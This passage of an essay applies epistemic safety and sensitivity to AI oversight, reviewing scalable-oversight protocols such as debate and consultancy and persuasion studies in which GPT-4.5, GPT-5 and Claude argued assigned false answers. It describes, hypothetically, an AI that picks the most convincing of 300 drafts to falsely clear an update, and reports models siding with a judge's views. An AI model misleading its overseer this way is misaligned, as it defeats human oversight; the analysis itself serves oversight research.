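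Researchers can look for unsafe diagnoses by constructing the relevant alternatives. DeGrave and colleagues, whose work Vandenburgh draws on, combined images of healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the detector did worse on these images. If the background can trigger a diagnosis in someone without the disease, even a correct diagnosis could easily have been wrong.

Vandenburgh also explains why the distance between two images does not measure how close two worlds are. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel might be different, yet that world is very close to ours. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images would be identical, but the hacker's world is far away. Vandenburgh suggests instead that an alternative is close if it is likely enough where people use the system. Suppose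 a detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is almost unknown, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because any patient it diagnoses with Covid could easily have had SARS.

The same reasoning applies to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system give a wrong answer. Vandenburgh denies that their mere possibility undermines knowledge. People cannot always tell the truth from a convincing lie either, but they still learn from what others tell them, as long as liars are not too common. Whether adversarial examples undermine knowledge depends on how likely such an attack is where the system is used.

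Nikolaj Pedersen takes a less favourable view in a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). Drawing on research into adversarial examples and image classifiers, he argues that many true beliefs based on AI are unsafe and so are not knowledge. The disagreement may depend on what makes a world close. If closeness is resemblance, an error on an image with a few altered pixels is close, because the image is almost exactly like the original. If closeness is probability, the error is close only where someone is likely to alter images. Vandenburgh's measure seems better suited to an overseer, who has limited time to check and needs to know which errors she is likely to meet.

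In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) suggests that robustness is to trustworthy behaviour roughly what safety is to knowledge. A system behaves robustly on an input if it behaves the same way on all relevantly similar inputs. Hornischer proves that one natural way of defining robustness fails. Suppose inputs are similar when they are within some fixed distance of each other, and any realistic input can change gradually into any other while staying realistic. If a system is robust whenever it classifies an image as a 2, it must also classify the next image along the path as a 2, and the one after that, so it classifies either every realistic image as a 2 or none. A fixed margin for error is therefore too strict near the boundary between two answers, and Hornischer considers margins that vary and definitions that use probability.

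Comparing safety to robustness has a more basic limit when judging arguments. Robustness requires the AI's answer to stay the same, while safety requires the resulting belief to be true. An AI that approves every update is perfectly robust, but an engineer who believes it may wrongly expect an update not to cause an outage. Getting the same answer to a reworded question is therefore no evidence of safety unless the grader also includes cases where that answer is false.

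### An AI that looks for whatever convinces

Vandenburgh's remark about liars does not cover cases where the system itself produces the arguments and selects them for being convincing. The following steps are inferences from the safety condition, and the numbers are invented.

The engineer's belief is unsafe only if there is a close world in which the update caused the outage and the AI still convinces her that it did not. If the shop's updates cause about a quarter of its outages, the update could easily have been at fault. Whether her belief is safe then depends on how easily the AI could have convinced her even if the update had been at fault.

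Suppose an AI writes one explanation clearing the update, whether or not the update was at fault. When it was at fault, the logs are hard to explain away, and only one such explanation in a hundred would convince her. The AI would mislead her only if it happened to write an unusually persuasive one.

Suppose instead that an AI drafts 300 explanations and sends the one she is most likely to accept. If each draft independently has a one-in-a-hundred chance of convincing her, and the AI can recognize the ones that would, it will find at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The misleading explanation is as rare among the drafts as before, but its rarity no longer makes the world in which she reads it remote, because only the update has to be different.

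In terms of Goldman's barn example, listening to an honest adviser who sometimes makes mistakes is like Henry driving through a district with a few facades. Listening to an AI that searches for convincing arguments is like Henry driving with a guide who knows which facades look best from the road and takes him to one whenever there is no real barn to show him. Even if the district has only one good facade, Henry is likely to see it.

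However, searching for convincing arguments does not always make a belief unsafe. If the AI first investigates the outage and only then looks for the clearest way to present what it found, the search would usually help the engineer, because if the update had been at fault, the AI would have looked for the most convincing way to tell her so. The danger comes from choosing a side before looking at the evidence, or for a reason unrelated to it, such as the engineer's evident hope that her update was fine. The students whom GPT-4.5 persuaded of false answers were in that situation, because the researchers had assigned the model its side.

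The AI's search for a convincing argument can also succeed only if there is one to find. If the engineer installs the update on a spare copy of the system and watches whether payments fail, the AI's wording cannot change the result. The organizer who checks a randomly chosen requirement of the conference schedule is protected in the same way. An overseer who relies on such checks can let the AI search without limit, provided that the AI cannot influence the checks.

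Some claims could not easily have been false. If an update only corrected a spelling mistake on a help page, it could hardly have brought payments down. By Sosa's condition, the engineer's belief that it did not is therefore safe, even if her AI would have said the same about any update. 3:16 AM makes the same point about dogmatic beliefs, which can be safe if they happen to match the world. A grader who wants to learn about the AI should therefore choose claims that could easily have been false.

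It may be hard to tell whether an AI has searched in this way, because training can have the same effect as drafting 300 explanations while the engineer waits. If developers reward a model over many thousands of answers whenever a reader finds them convincing, the first explanation it writes may already be the kind that a search would have picked. In that case, its one draft gives the engineer no more protection than the best of 300. A grader needs to know how often the AI's false explanations convince people, and a record of discarded drafts would not show this.

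## Replacing possible worlds with probabilities

Nozick's condition depends on the closest worlds where the claim is false, and it is either met or not. A grader who counts how often an AI's false explanations convince people is measuring something slightly different, a frequency, which comes in degrees and which the grader can estimate by trying many cases. In *Sensitivity and Closure*, Roush (2012) rebuilds Nozick's theory in a similar way, replacing counterfactuals with conditional probabilities.

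### Roush's conditions

On Roush's account, the overseer tracks p if:

1. P(she does not believe p | p is false) > s
2. P(she believes p | p is true) > t

The vertical bar means "given that". A sensible evaluator sets the thresholds s and t above one half, based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The evaluator need not be the believer. The shop's owner might set s at 0.99 and t at only 0.7, because keeping a faulty update costs the shop more than removing a sound one.

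If p is true and the overseer believes it, meeting both conditions is enough for knowledge. Roush does not make them necessary, because she also counts as knowledge some beliefs that a person infers from beliefs that track the truth.

Roush gives two reasons for the change. Nobody has found a principled way to measure how similar other worlds are to ours, and similarity does not seem to be what matters anyway. Suppose you are looking at a tree. If landscapers had cut it down and hauled it away, you would not believe it was there. But a tiny cosmic ray might instead have vaporized the tree and taken its place, looking from where you stand just like a full-sized tree. The laws of physics allow this, though it is wildly improbable. Apart from the missing tree, the world with the ray is almost identical to ours, whereas the world with the landscapers also contains a crew, heavy equipment and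 a truck. If closeness is similarity, the world with the ray is closer, and since you would still believe in the tree there, your belief fails Nozick's condition. Yet most people would say you know there is a tree. Roush concludes that we care about the situations we have a good chance of running into.

With conditional probabilities, every way p could be false counts in proportion to its probability. If the ray accounts for a billionth of the probability that the tree is gone, it can raise the chance of a false belief by at most a billionth. The engineer can treat forged logs the same way. She only has to estimate how often forgers get in, not how far away the forger's world is.

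Even with probabilities, the chance that a false claim would convince the overseer still depends on how the grader describes the overseer's method. Roush calls her formulas schematic for that reason.

### Acceptance rates and base rates

For an overseer who reads many arguments, Roush's conditions can be stated using two rates. The true-acceptance rate is how often an argument convinces the overseer when its claim is true, and the false-acceptance rate is how often an argument convinces her when its claim is false. In this simple form, sensitivity is a low false-acceptance rate, and the counterpart of safety is a high probability that a claim is true given that the overseer has accepted it. Williamson would not call this safety, because he denies that safety is a matter of probability, but the overseer needs this probability when deciding whether to act.

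Suppose she accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. She is then three times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. By Bayes' theorem, her acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio.

Suppose an AI argues to a user for 1,000 claims about outages, of which 200 are true. She accepts 180 of the true claims and 240 of the 800 false ones, so about 43% of the claims she accepts are true. The AI then argues for 1,000 claims about routine updates, of which 900 are true. She accepts 810 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones, so about 96% of the claims she accepts are true. Her method is equally sensitive in both settings, since she accepts 30% of false claims in each, but it is much safer in the second. A shop that tested its AI on routine updates and then relied on it in emergencies could find that most of the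 claims it accepted were false, even though its acceptance rates for true and false claims hadn't changed. To raise the share of accepted claims that are true from 43% to 95% in emergencies, while still accepting 90% of true claims, the shop would have to cut its false-acceptance rate from 30% to about 1.2%.

A low false-acceptance rate does not by itself make an overseer's acceptance good evidence. If she accepts 1% of false claims and 1% of true ones, she is very hard to fool, but her acceptance is no evidence that a claim is true, because the ratio of the two rates is 1. If she accepts 1% of false claims and 30% of true ones, the ratio is 30 and her acceptance is strong evidence, although she misses most true claims and fails Roush's condition on believing truths.

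The disk forecast looks better when judged by probabilities than by possible worlds. The AI would have made the same forecast whether or not this disk was about to fail, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But only one disk in 1,200 fails in a given month, so the forecast has about a 99.9% probability of being true. The engineer learns only the base rate from the argument, and nothing specific to her disk, but she may not have known the base rate, and it is a good reason to leave the disk in place.

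### The agent score difference

Researchers on *scalable oversight* look for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They have proposed many procedures, called protocols, and their experiments have usually compared these by the accuracy of the judge's answers. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this is the wrong measure. Their counterexample is a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose on a sample of school arithmetic problems, it defended the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge who followed OpenTrust would therefore be very accurate without overseeing the AI at all.

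They propose the *agent score difference* instead:

log p(true side) − log p(false side)

Here p(true side) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false side) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that. In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

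For a single question, this is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, if we read the judge's probabilities as acceptance rates. The ratio in their example is only 4/3, so an overseer who thought a claim as likely true as false would move to 57% on accepting it. Rates of 0.9 and 0.3 would give a ratio of 3, whose logarithm is about 1.1.

Sudhir and colleagues treat the judge's probability as a score that a developer might use to train the AI. The difference then measures how much higher the AI would score by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood, which a developer would want to know before training with a protocol.

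Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure in a small experiment on 100 grade-school word problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each problem, and stronger models then argued for the right or the wrong answer to a single weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. Some of the arguing models had a calculator, but the judge did not. In reporting the results, they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors and cannot become infinite. On that scale, zero means truth has no advantage, and the maximum is 2.

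| Protocol | What the judge does | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Hears two AIs defend opposite answers | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | Answers without hearing any AI | 1.235 |
| Single argument | Reads one AI's argument for one answer | 1.229 |
| Consultancy | Hears one AI and can question it | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Assuming the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to 1, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% unaided and about 86% after the best debates, a modest gain measured with one judge on 100 questions. Reading a single argument, which Sudhir and colleagues use as a stand-in for training on human ratings, did not favor the right answer any more than reading nothing did.

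Consultancy did far worse, and they suggest that questioning the AI made the judge, GPT-4o-mini, easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the consultants also had different instructions. The AIs that wrote a single argument had the same prompt as the debaters, which was written for arguing against an opponent, while the consultants' prompt was written for arguing to the judge without one.

Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as a demonstration. It depends on models playing a dishonest adviser reasonably well when told to. Because an average can hide a rare disaster, they suggest also looking at a protocol's worst cases. Experiments with human judges have since provided more evidence on how often false arguments succeed.

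### Changing the side or changing the truth

Sudhir and colleagues describe their two probabilities as belonging to two different worlds. The worlds differ in which answer the AI defends, and the correct answer is the same in both. The talk of worlds makes the measure sound like Nozick's condition, but his condition keeps the claim fixed and supposes that it is false.

The results can differ widely. OpenTrust has an agent score difference of zero, but it does fairly well on a probabilistic version of Nozick's condition, because if a different answer had been correct, Claude would usually have defended that answer, and the judge would have believed it.

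To see when the two agree, assume that the overseer accepts p only if the AI argues for it. Then:

P(she accepts p | p is false) = P(AI argues for p | p is false) × P(the argument convinces her | AI argues for p and p is false)

An assigned-side test, in which the grader tells the AI which answer to defend, measures only how convincing the argument is. Suppose that true arguments convince her 80% of the time and false ones 60%, and that the AI defends the truth 90% of the time when it chooses its own side. Her true-acceptance rate is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and her false-acceptance rate is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The likelihood ratio is 12, whereas the assigned-side test would give 80/60, or 4/3. If the AI chose its side by tossing a coin, the rates would be 40% and 30%, and the ratio would again be 4/3.

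So the two tests agree if the AI's choice of side does not depend on the truth, for instance because someone assigned it or because the AI always tells the engineer that her update was fine. Otherwise the assigned-side test gives an honest AI no credit for its honesty. Sudhir and colleagues intend this, because today's models may be truthful in ways that more capable ones will not be. A cautious overseer could use the assigned-side figure to estimate how much protection she would still have if the AI's choice of side stopped depending on the truth.

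The tests can also differ because the truth affects the evidence. A faulty update, for example, might put errors in the logs. Suppose that the update was in fact harmless, and a grader tells one AI to defend it and another to blame it. The second AI has to argue from the logs of a harmless update, so its success rate measures how easily an AI can talk the engineer into a false accusation. The shop is more worried about false reassurance. To measure that, the grader needs past outages that updates did cause, and an AI that argues each time that the update was harmless. This test is much closer to Nozick's question, because the claim stays the same from case to case while its truth varies.

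### Verdicts that would have been the same anyway

Legal theorists have a similar problem. Suppose a bus injures someone, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts will accept her evidence. If there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, courts will generally not hold it liable on that basis, although the chance of a mistake is the same. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, point out that the witness's evidence is sensitive. If the bus had belonged to someone else, she would probably not have said it was blue. The company's market share would have been the same whoever owned the bus.

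The likelihood ratio separates the two cases as well. Suppose half the buses in the witness's town are blue and she names the owner correctly 70% of the time, whoever it is. Her testimony has a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3, and raises the probability from 50% to 70%. The market share has a ratio of 1, and the 70% is the court's starting probability. The two verdicts are equally safe but differ in sensitivity, the reverse of the routine updates and the emergencies.

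Enoch and colleagues do not think this difference should matter to a court for its own sake. They ask which of two criminal justice systems you would choose for your children. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, and the other uses less sensitive evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

They distrust statistical evidence because it weakens the incentive to obey the law. Suppose that a thousand people attend a match, only ten of them have bought tickets, and John is deciding whether to buy one. If courts convict people of gatecrashing on the attendance figures alone, he will face conviction whether he pays or not, so the law gives him no reason to pay. The argument adapts Chris Sanchirico's explanation of why courts are wary of evidence about a defendant's character. When someone is deciding whether to commit a crime, his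 character and record are already fixed, so a court that convicts on them gives him less reason to refrain.

The law deters John only if he can truly think, "If I do not crash the gates, they will not punish me." After he has crashed them, this becomes the counterfactual that if he had not crashed them, the court would not have punished him, which is an instance of the sensitivity condition. So a court that cares about deterrence has reason to want sensitive evidence even if it does not care about knowledge.

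An insensitive grade has a similar defect, although this comparison is an inference, since Enoch and colleagues were writing about courts. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever an overseer accepts its argument. If she would have accepted a false argument just as readily, the reward does not favour true ones. This matters even if the AI does not deliberate as John does, because training strengthens whatever earned the reward. An agent score difference of zero, as under OpenTrust, describes this situation.

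A grader that accepts an AI's arguments because 95% of the AI's earlier claims were true is relying on something like character evidence. Most of what the grader accepts may well be true, but the AI would earn the same reward today for a false argument. Enoch and colleagues note that relying on people's records also gives them a reason not to acquire bad ones. Rewarding an AI for its record could likewise encourage honesty while the record is forming, but this incentive would weaken once the grader stopped checking.

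The incentive argument doesn't apply to a decision that no one will use to reward or punish. An engineer who rejected the disk forecast merely because it was insensitive would show the fetishism that Enoch and colleagues warn against. They hold that even in court, better incentives have to make up for the accuracy a judge loses by excluding good statistical evidence.

### Replies on legal proof

Pardo's *Safety vs. sensitivity* (2018) argues that safety explains the law of evidence better than sensitivity does. In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre reply that their incentive argument would hold even if that were true, because it requires only that verdicts depend on what people do. They claim only that sensitivity is often a good feature of a belief.

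Pritchard agrees that statistical evidence is a poor basis for a verdict, but his reason is that it leaves too much risk, in a sense that probability does not capture. *Legal risk, legal evidence and the arithmetic of criminal justice* (Pritchard 2018) describes two hidden bombs. One will explode if certain numbers come up in the next lottery draw. The other will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. The odds are 14 million to one in both cases. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is much riskier because its explosion, like a win for Suzy's ticket, is a close possibility. By the same reasoning, a justice system could convict very few innocent people even though a wrongful conviction could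 easily happen.

An overseer has little reason to follow Pritchard here. The two bombs would kill the same number of people equally often, and if she could defuse only one, it is hard to see what she would gain by choosing the lottery bomb. Pritchard cites psychological research in which people accept that a serious injury is much more probable in a car than on a train but do not regard driving as especially risky. He takes this as evidence that people judge risk by closeness. He may be right, but someone who chose how to travel on that basis would be more likely to get hurt.

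Critics have also objected that courts cannot see which possible worlds are close. In reply, Pritchard's *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (2022) distinguishes the actual risk from the best judgement someone can make of it with limited information. A person responsible for a nuclear power station may not know how likely an earthquake is, but she can add a second safety system that starts if the first one fails. Similarly, Pritchard thinks courts should demand corroborating evidence before they convict. This advice is useful when there are no reliable rates. An overseer of a new AI cannot yet say how often it would mislead her, but she can find out whether any independent check would catch a false claim before she acted on it.

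Mortini (2022), in *Knowledge and Legal Proof Between Modality and Explanation*, argues that neither sensitivity nor safety separates good legal evidence from bad. If safety requires a belief to be true in most close worlds, verdicts based on statistics can pass. If it requires truth in all of them, even ordinary eyewitnesses fail. In his example, an accident victim asks an honest bystander which company's bus hit her, but she could easily have asked the one person in the crowd who would have lied. Replacing close worlds with a probability does not solve this problem, because a 70% market share meets any threshold that a 70% reliable witness meets.

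Mortini's most interesting case against sensitivity concerns a prisoner who helped attack a guard. Another prisoner, who hates him, plans to frame him by tampering with the evidence, but finds an authentic videotape that already shows the attack and leaves it alone. If the first prisoner had been innocent, the second would have doctored the tape and the court would still have convicted the first. The verdict is therefore insensitive, yet Mortini sees no good reason to discard the tape.

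If the schemer was sure to produce a damning tape whenever the real one was not damning, and the court could not tell a doctored tape from an authentic one, then a damning tape was equally likely to appear whether the prisoner was guilty or innocent. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a court that knew about the schemer should not let the tape change its mind. The tape seems like good evidence to us only because we know it is authentic, which the court does not. An overseer is in the court's position if she knows that her AI would have argued just as convincingly for p had p been false. The argument may be honest, but she cannot tell.

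## How often AI arguments for false answers convince people and models

An overseer rarely knows how convincingly her AI would have argued for a false claim, but researchers can measure this for AIs in general with assigned-side tests. The *truth advantage* is how much more often an AI succeeds when arguing for true answers than for false ones.

### What a student's agreement was worth

Jones and colleagues ran four such experiments. In the last conversation of the first one, GPT-4.5 defended true and false answers about equally often and, as noted earlier, won over 76% of students with the true ones and 82% with the false ones. If you know only that it won a student over, the probability that its answer was true is

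(0.5 × 0.76) / (0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.82) ≈ 0.48

Before the conversation, the answer the AI argued for had a 0.5 probability of being true. Once a student agreed with it, that probability was about 0.48. The drop means little, because with roughly sixty students on each side, chance could easily put the figure anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.53. But even 0.53 would make a student's agreement almost worthless as evidence. Students who kept their original answers did no better, since they resisted 24% of the true answers and 18% of the false ones, so an answer that a student rejected was true about 57% of the time.

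Jones and colleagues also varied the AI's track record. GPT-4.5 defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. In the last conversation, it persuaded 95% of students after a perfect record, 80% after a mixed one and 61% after four wrong answers, even though students in the last group rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. So the students did learn from its record, but the record had no bearing on which side it took in the last conversation. After a perfect record, it persuaded 23 of the 24 students to whom it defended a false answer.

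### Without feedback

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 128 other students, who did not learn the right answers. They expected these students to still notice indirect signs of unreliability, such as the AI contradicting something they knew. In the last conversation, however, GPT-4.5 persuaded 90% of students after a perfect record, 88% after a mixed one and 89% after four wrong answers.

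In both experiments, the last conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure about. For the third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The AI always defended the wrong answer, and the researchers randomly chose which students got feedback. With feedback, GPT-4.5 persuaded 67% of students when it had a perfect record and 21% when it had given four wrong answers in a row. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

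Some students in this experiment saw only a hint, a single message that named an answer without giving reasons. On the last question, where the AI's answer was false, hints persuaded 17% of students and conversations persuaded 42%, so giving reasons more than doubled the AI's success. On the earlier questions, reasons helped even more when the answer was true. Among students who had no feedback and disagreed with the AI at first, conversations persuaded 81% and hints 25% when the AI was right, compared with 48% and 32% when it was wrong. The students who heard true answers all had an AI that was right every time, which may account for part of this gap. Still, the results suggest that an argument can give a confident reader useful information that a bare assertion does not.

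### When the truth helps

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, who was also told to defend an assigned answer. The 263 people who made the decisions were about 90% sure of their original answers on average, and all received feedback. In the last conversation, human advisers did far better with true answers than with false ones. GPT-5 also did better with true answers, but the difference just missed statistical significance. GPT-5 was more successful than the human advisers at defending both true and false answers.

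The table gives the shares of people who switched to the adviser's answer, counting only conversations in which they initially disagreed with it. The last column repeats the calculation for Experiment 1, assuming that half the answers the adviser defends are true.

| Adviser and conversation | Switched when the answer was true | Switched when it was false | Probability that an accepted answer is true |
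|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, last conversation, unsure students (Experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-4.5, first conversation, confident students (Experiments 1 and 2) | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-5, last conversation, confident adults (Experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| Human adviser, last conversation, confident adults (Experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| Both AIs, all suitable conversations (Experiments 1 to 4) | 81% | 71% | 53% |

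The last row pools 677 conversations in which the AI's side did not depend on its track record. Suppose an AI with these rates is right nine times out of ten when it chooses its own side. An overseer's acceptance would then raise the probability that the AI's answer is true from 90% to 91%, so nearly all her confidence in the answer should come from the AI's accuracy rather than her own judgement.

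The pooled figure averages over a large effect of confidence. From the same conversations, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI's truth advantage was about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% sure of their original answer and about 17 points with people who were 90% sure. Between those two confidence levels, the AI's estimated success fell from 82% to 60% against people who had been right, but only from 83% to 77% against people who had been wrong. People who are sure of a true answer often know something that counts against the false one. But people usually consult an AI about things they are unsure of, and even at 90% confidence these rates would raise the probability that an answer is true from 50% to only about 56% once a person accepts it.

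GPT-4.5 also sometimes gave up defending a false answer, which accounts for part of the truth advantage. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the student has to say when the jar was half full (day 9). When GPT-4.5 was told to argue for day 5, it gave up 54% of the time. Across all the experiments, AI advisers abandoned a false answer in 8% of conversations and a true one only once in 1,467. When the researchers left out the 12 conversations in the pooled sample where the adviser gave up, the truth advantage shrank to 8 points and was no longer quite significant. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the sourdough question. A grader should therefore not rely on a truth advantage that comes from a model failing to follow instructions to mislead.

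The arguments for true and false answers differed more than the students' reactions to them. Jones and colleagues had a later model, GPT-5.5, label the transcripts. It found false statements or faulty reasoning in 94% of the conversations in which the AI defended a false answer and 7% of those in which it defended a true one. An overseer who rejected every argument with such a flaw would have accepted 93% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 15. This ratio overstates how much checking could help her, because GPT-5.5 probably knew most of the right answers, and anyone who knows that a conclusion is false knows to look for a mistake. Still, the labels suggest that the arguments the students saw for false answers were not flawless.

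### Paid advisers and conspiracy theories

The students had no financial reason to get the answers right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two options per question. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The others chatted during the quiz with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for each successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to defend the right answer or the wrong one.

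People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude defended the right answer and fell to 55% when it defended the wrong one. The paid humans changed accuracy less, to 78% and 62%. So quiz takers chose Claude's answer 82% of the time when it was true and 45% when it was false. If half of Claude's answers are true, an answer that Claude defends and the quiz taker chooses has about a 65% chance of being true, compared with 70% for an answer that someone chose alone.

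These rates look better than those of Jones and colleagues because they include people who would have chosen the answer anyway. For a rough comparison, assume that Claude never drove anyone away from the answer it defended. It then persuaded about 41% of the people who would otherwise have been wrong and about 22% of those who would otherwise have been right. By this estimate, Claude persuaded far fewer people than GPT-4.5 did and had a larger truth advantage. The payments may be part of the reason, though the questions and models also differed.

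In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a Chinese model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People answered 75% of questions correctly on their own, 84% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 58% when it argued for the wrong one. In both experiments, the AI's success rate with false answers fell by 1 to 2 percentage points with each question, while its success rate with true answers did not fall significantly. People who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while the AI argued against it agreed with the AI less often afterwards. This is the kind of learning that Jones and colleagues did not find without feedback, but Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

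Much earlier research on AI persuasion tested only whether models could persuade people of true beliefs, such as that a conspiracy theory is false. These tests give only the true-acceptance rate, so they can't show whether a model's success in persuading people is evidence that its claim is true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested models arguing both for and against conspiracy theories. Models instructed to mislead increased people's belief in the theories. Arguments against the theories were more likely to produce very large changes in belief, but with some models, arguing for a theory changed people's beliefs at least as much as arguing against it.

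At least one model refused most requests to promote a conspiracy theory. Its refusals make an overseer who uses it safer, but they don't show how well she would resist the false argument if the model made it. In the same study, an immediate correction of the AI's false claims typically left people believing the theory *less* than they had at the start. An overseer who always hears a reply before she decides may therefore have a much lower false-acceptance rate than one who decides right after the AI's argument, if whoever replies knows the truth.

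### Two AIs on opposite sides

In a debate, the reply comes from an opposing AI, which need not know the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with judges who had to answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The AIs had the stories and could quote them, and software confirmed which quotations were exact. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% after questioning a single AI consultant, and 88% after a debate. Language models acting as judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%.

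The consultants defended true and false answers equally often, so their truth advantage can be calculated from these accuracies. If they convinced a share T of judges when defending true answers and a share F when defending false ones, average accuracy was (T + 1 − F)/2 and the truth advantage was T − F. For human judges, 78% accuracy therefore means a truth advantage of 56 percentage points, compared with 10 points in the pooled conversations of Jones and colleagues. The exact quotations probably help explain the gap, because the judge could see that a made-up passage was unverified. In addition, the judges were paid annotators whom the researchers had trained and selected, and the consultants were 2023 models.

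Khan and colleagues also had the AIs write up to 16 drafts and send the one that another model judged most persuasive, much as the engineer's hypothetical AI picked the best of 300. With a model as judge, this helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer, and accuracy fell. It helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, and accuracy rose. A lone consultant's success in persuading the judge therefore became weaker evidence that its answer was right, while a debater's success became stronger evidence. These results may not hold for today's models or for questions with no text to quote, and Jones and colleagues call for tests of debate on factual questions like theirs.

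An AI might argue better for a true answer because it is true, or because the AI already believes it. The two explanations predict different results when the AI is sincerely mistaken. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of belief separately, using 145 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four did better when defending what they believed, both as debaters and as consultants.

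However, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to pick the same side of a question whichever debater defended it (78% to 86% of the time, depending on the format). Models with similar training may well share moral views, and if the judge shared the debaters' views, they would have won more often when defending them because the judge already agreed. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's belief, it rated those that went against the belief as clearer and more relevant. These results are evidence that models win more often when they defend what they believe, but not that their arguments are better.

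Carro and colleagues also found that when they described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own and let the model choose a side, it often chose the judge's. An AI that does this isn't choosing its side based on what it believes, so an overseer can't count on its honesty to make up for her own poor judgement.

The human advisers in Jones and colleagues' study also provide some evidence about how an adviser's beliefs affect persuasion. When they defended an answer they had originally rejected, they convinced people 74% of the time if it was true and 26% of the time if it was false. When they defended their own answer, the rates were 56% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. So people may find it harder to recognize a false answer when the adviser believes it. The results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of belief, because the true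 answer was also the one the model would have given. The models' advantage when arguing for true answers might disappear on questions they get wrong, and an overseer does not know which those are.

### From an average to one belief

All these percentages describe a kind of method, such as asking GPT-4.5 about a physics puzzle when you are unsure of the answer. But whether one person's belief is sensitive depends on what she would have believed if that claim had been false. In the last conversations of Experiment 1, the AI defended true answers to students who had been wrong and false answers to students who had been right. The 76% and the 82% therefore came from different people discussing different questions, and nobody heard the same AI argue both sides of a question.

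Average rates do put some limits on individual beliefs. Suppose that the two groups in Experiment 4 were alike, and that an AI defending a false answer fairly represents the case in which the claim is false. Out of every 100 people, GPT-5 would convince 78 of a true answer and 63 of a false one. These add up to 141, so between 41 and 63 people would accept whichever answer GPT-5 argued for. Between 53% and 81% of the 78 who believe the truth would therefore have been convinced of a falsehood too. Nozick's condition is stricter, because it also excludes anyone who *might* have been convinced, and GPT-5 might have written a better argument on another attempt. Many of these true beliefs are therefore insensitive, but the rates do not identify which people hold them.

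How persuasive a false argument is can depend heavily on the claim. It is hard to argue that a jar whose contents double daily was half full five days before it was full. But Jones and colleagues found that false arguments won more often than true ones on whether 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, equals 1. Persuasion also depends on the person. People who enjoy hard thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some people chose Claude's answer on only 10% of questions, while others chose it on all of them.

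The engineer's belief about her update could therefore be sensitive even if the AI convinces 63% of people of false answers. For example, a faulty update might have filled the logs with errors that she would have recognized whatever the AI said. Conversely, her belief could be insensitive even with an AI that misleads people only 5% of the time, if this is one of the faults it explains away. The average is a reasonable starting estimate when she knows nothing more about the case, and she should adjust it using what she knows about these logs and this update. The shop's owner has to decide whether engineers may rely on the AI for the next hundred outages, so the owner does need the average, measured on outages like the shop's own.

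## What counts as the same method

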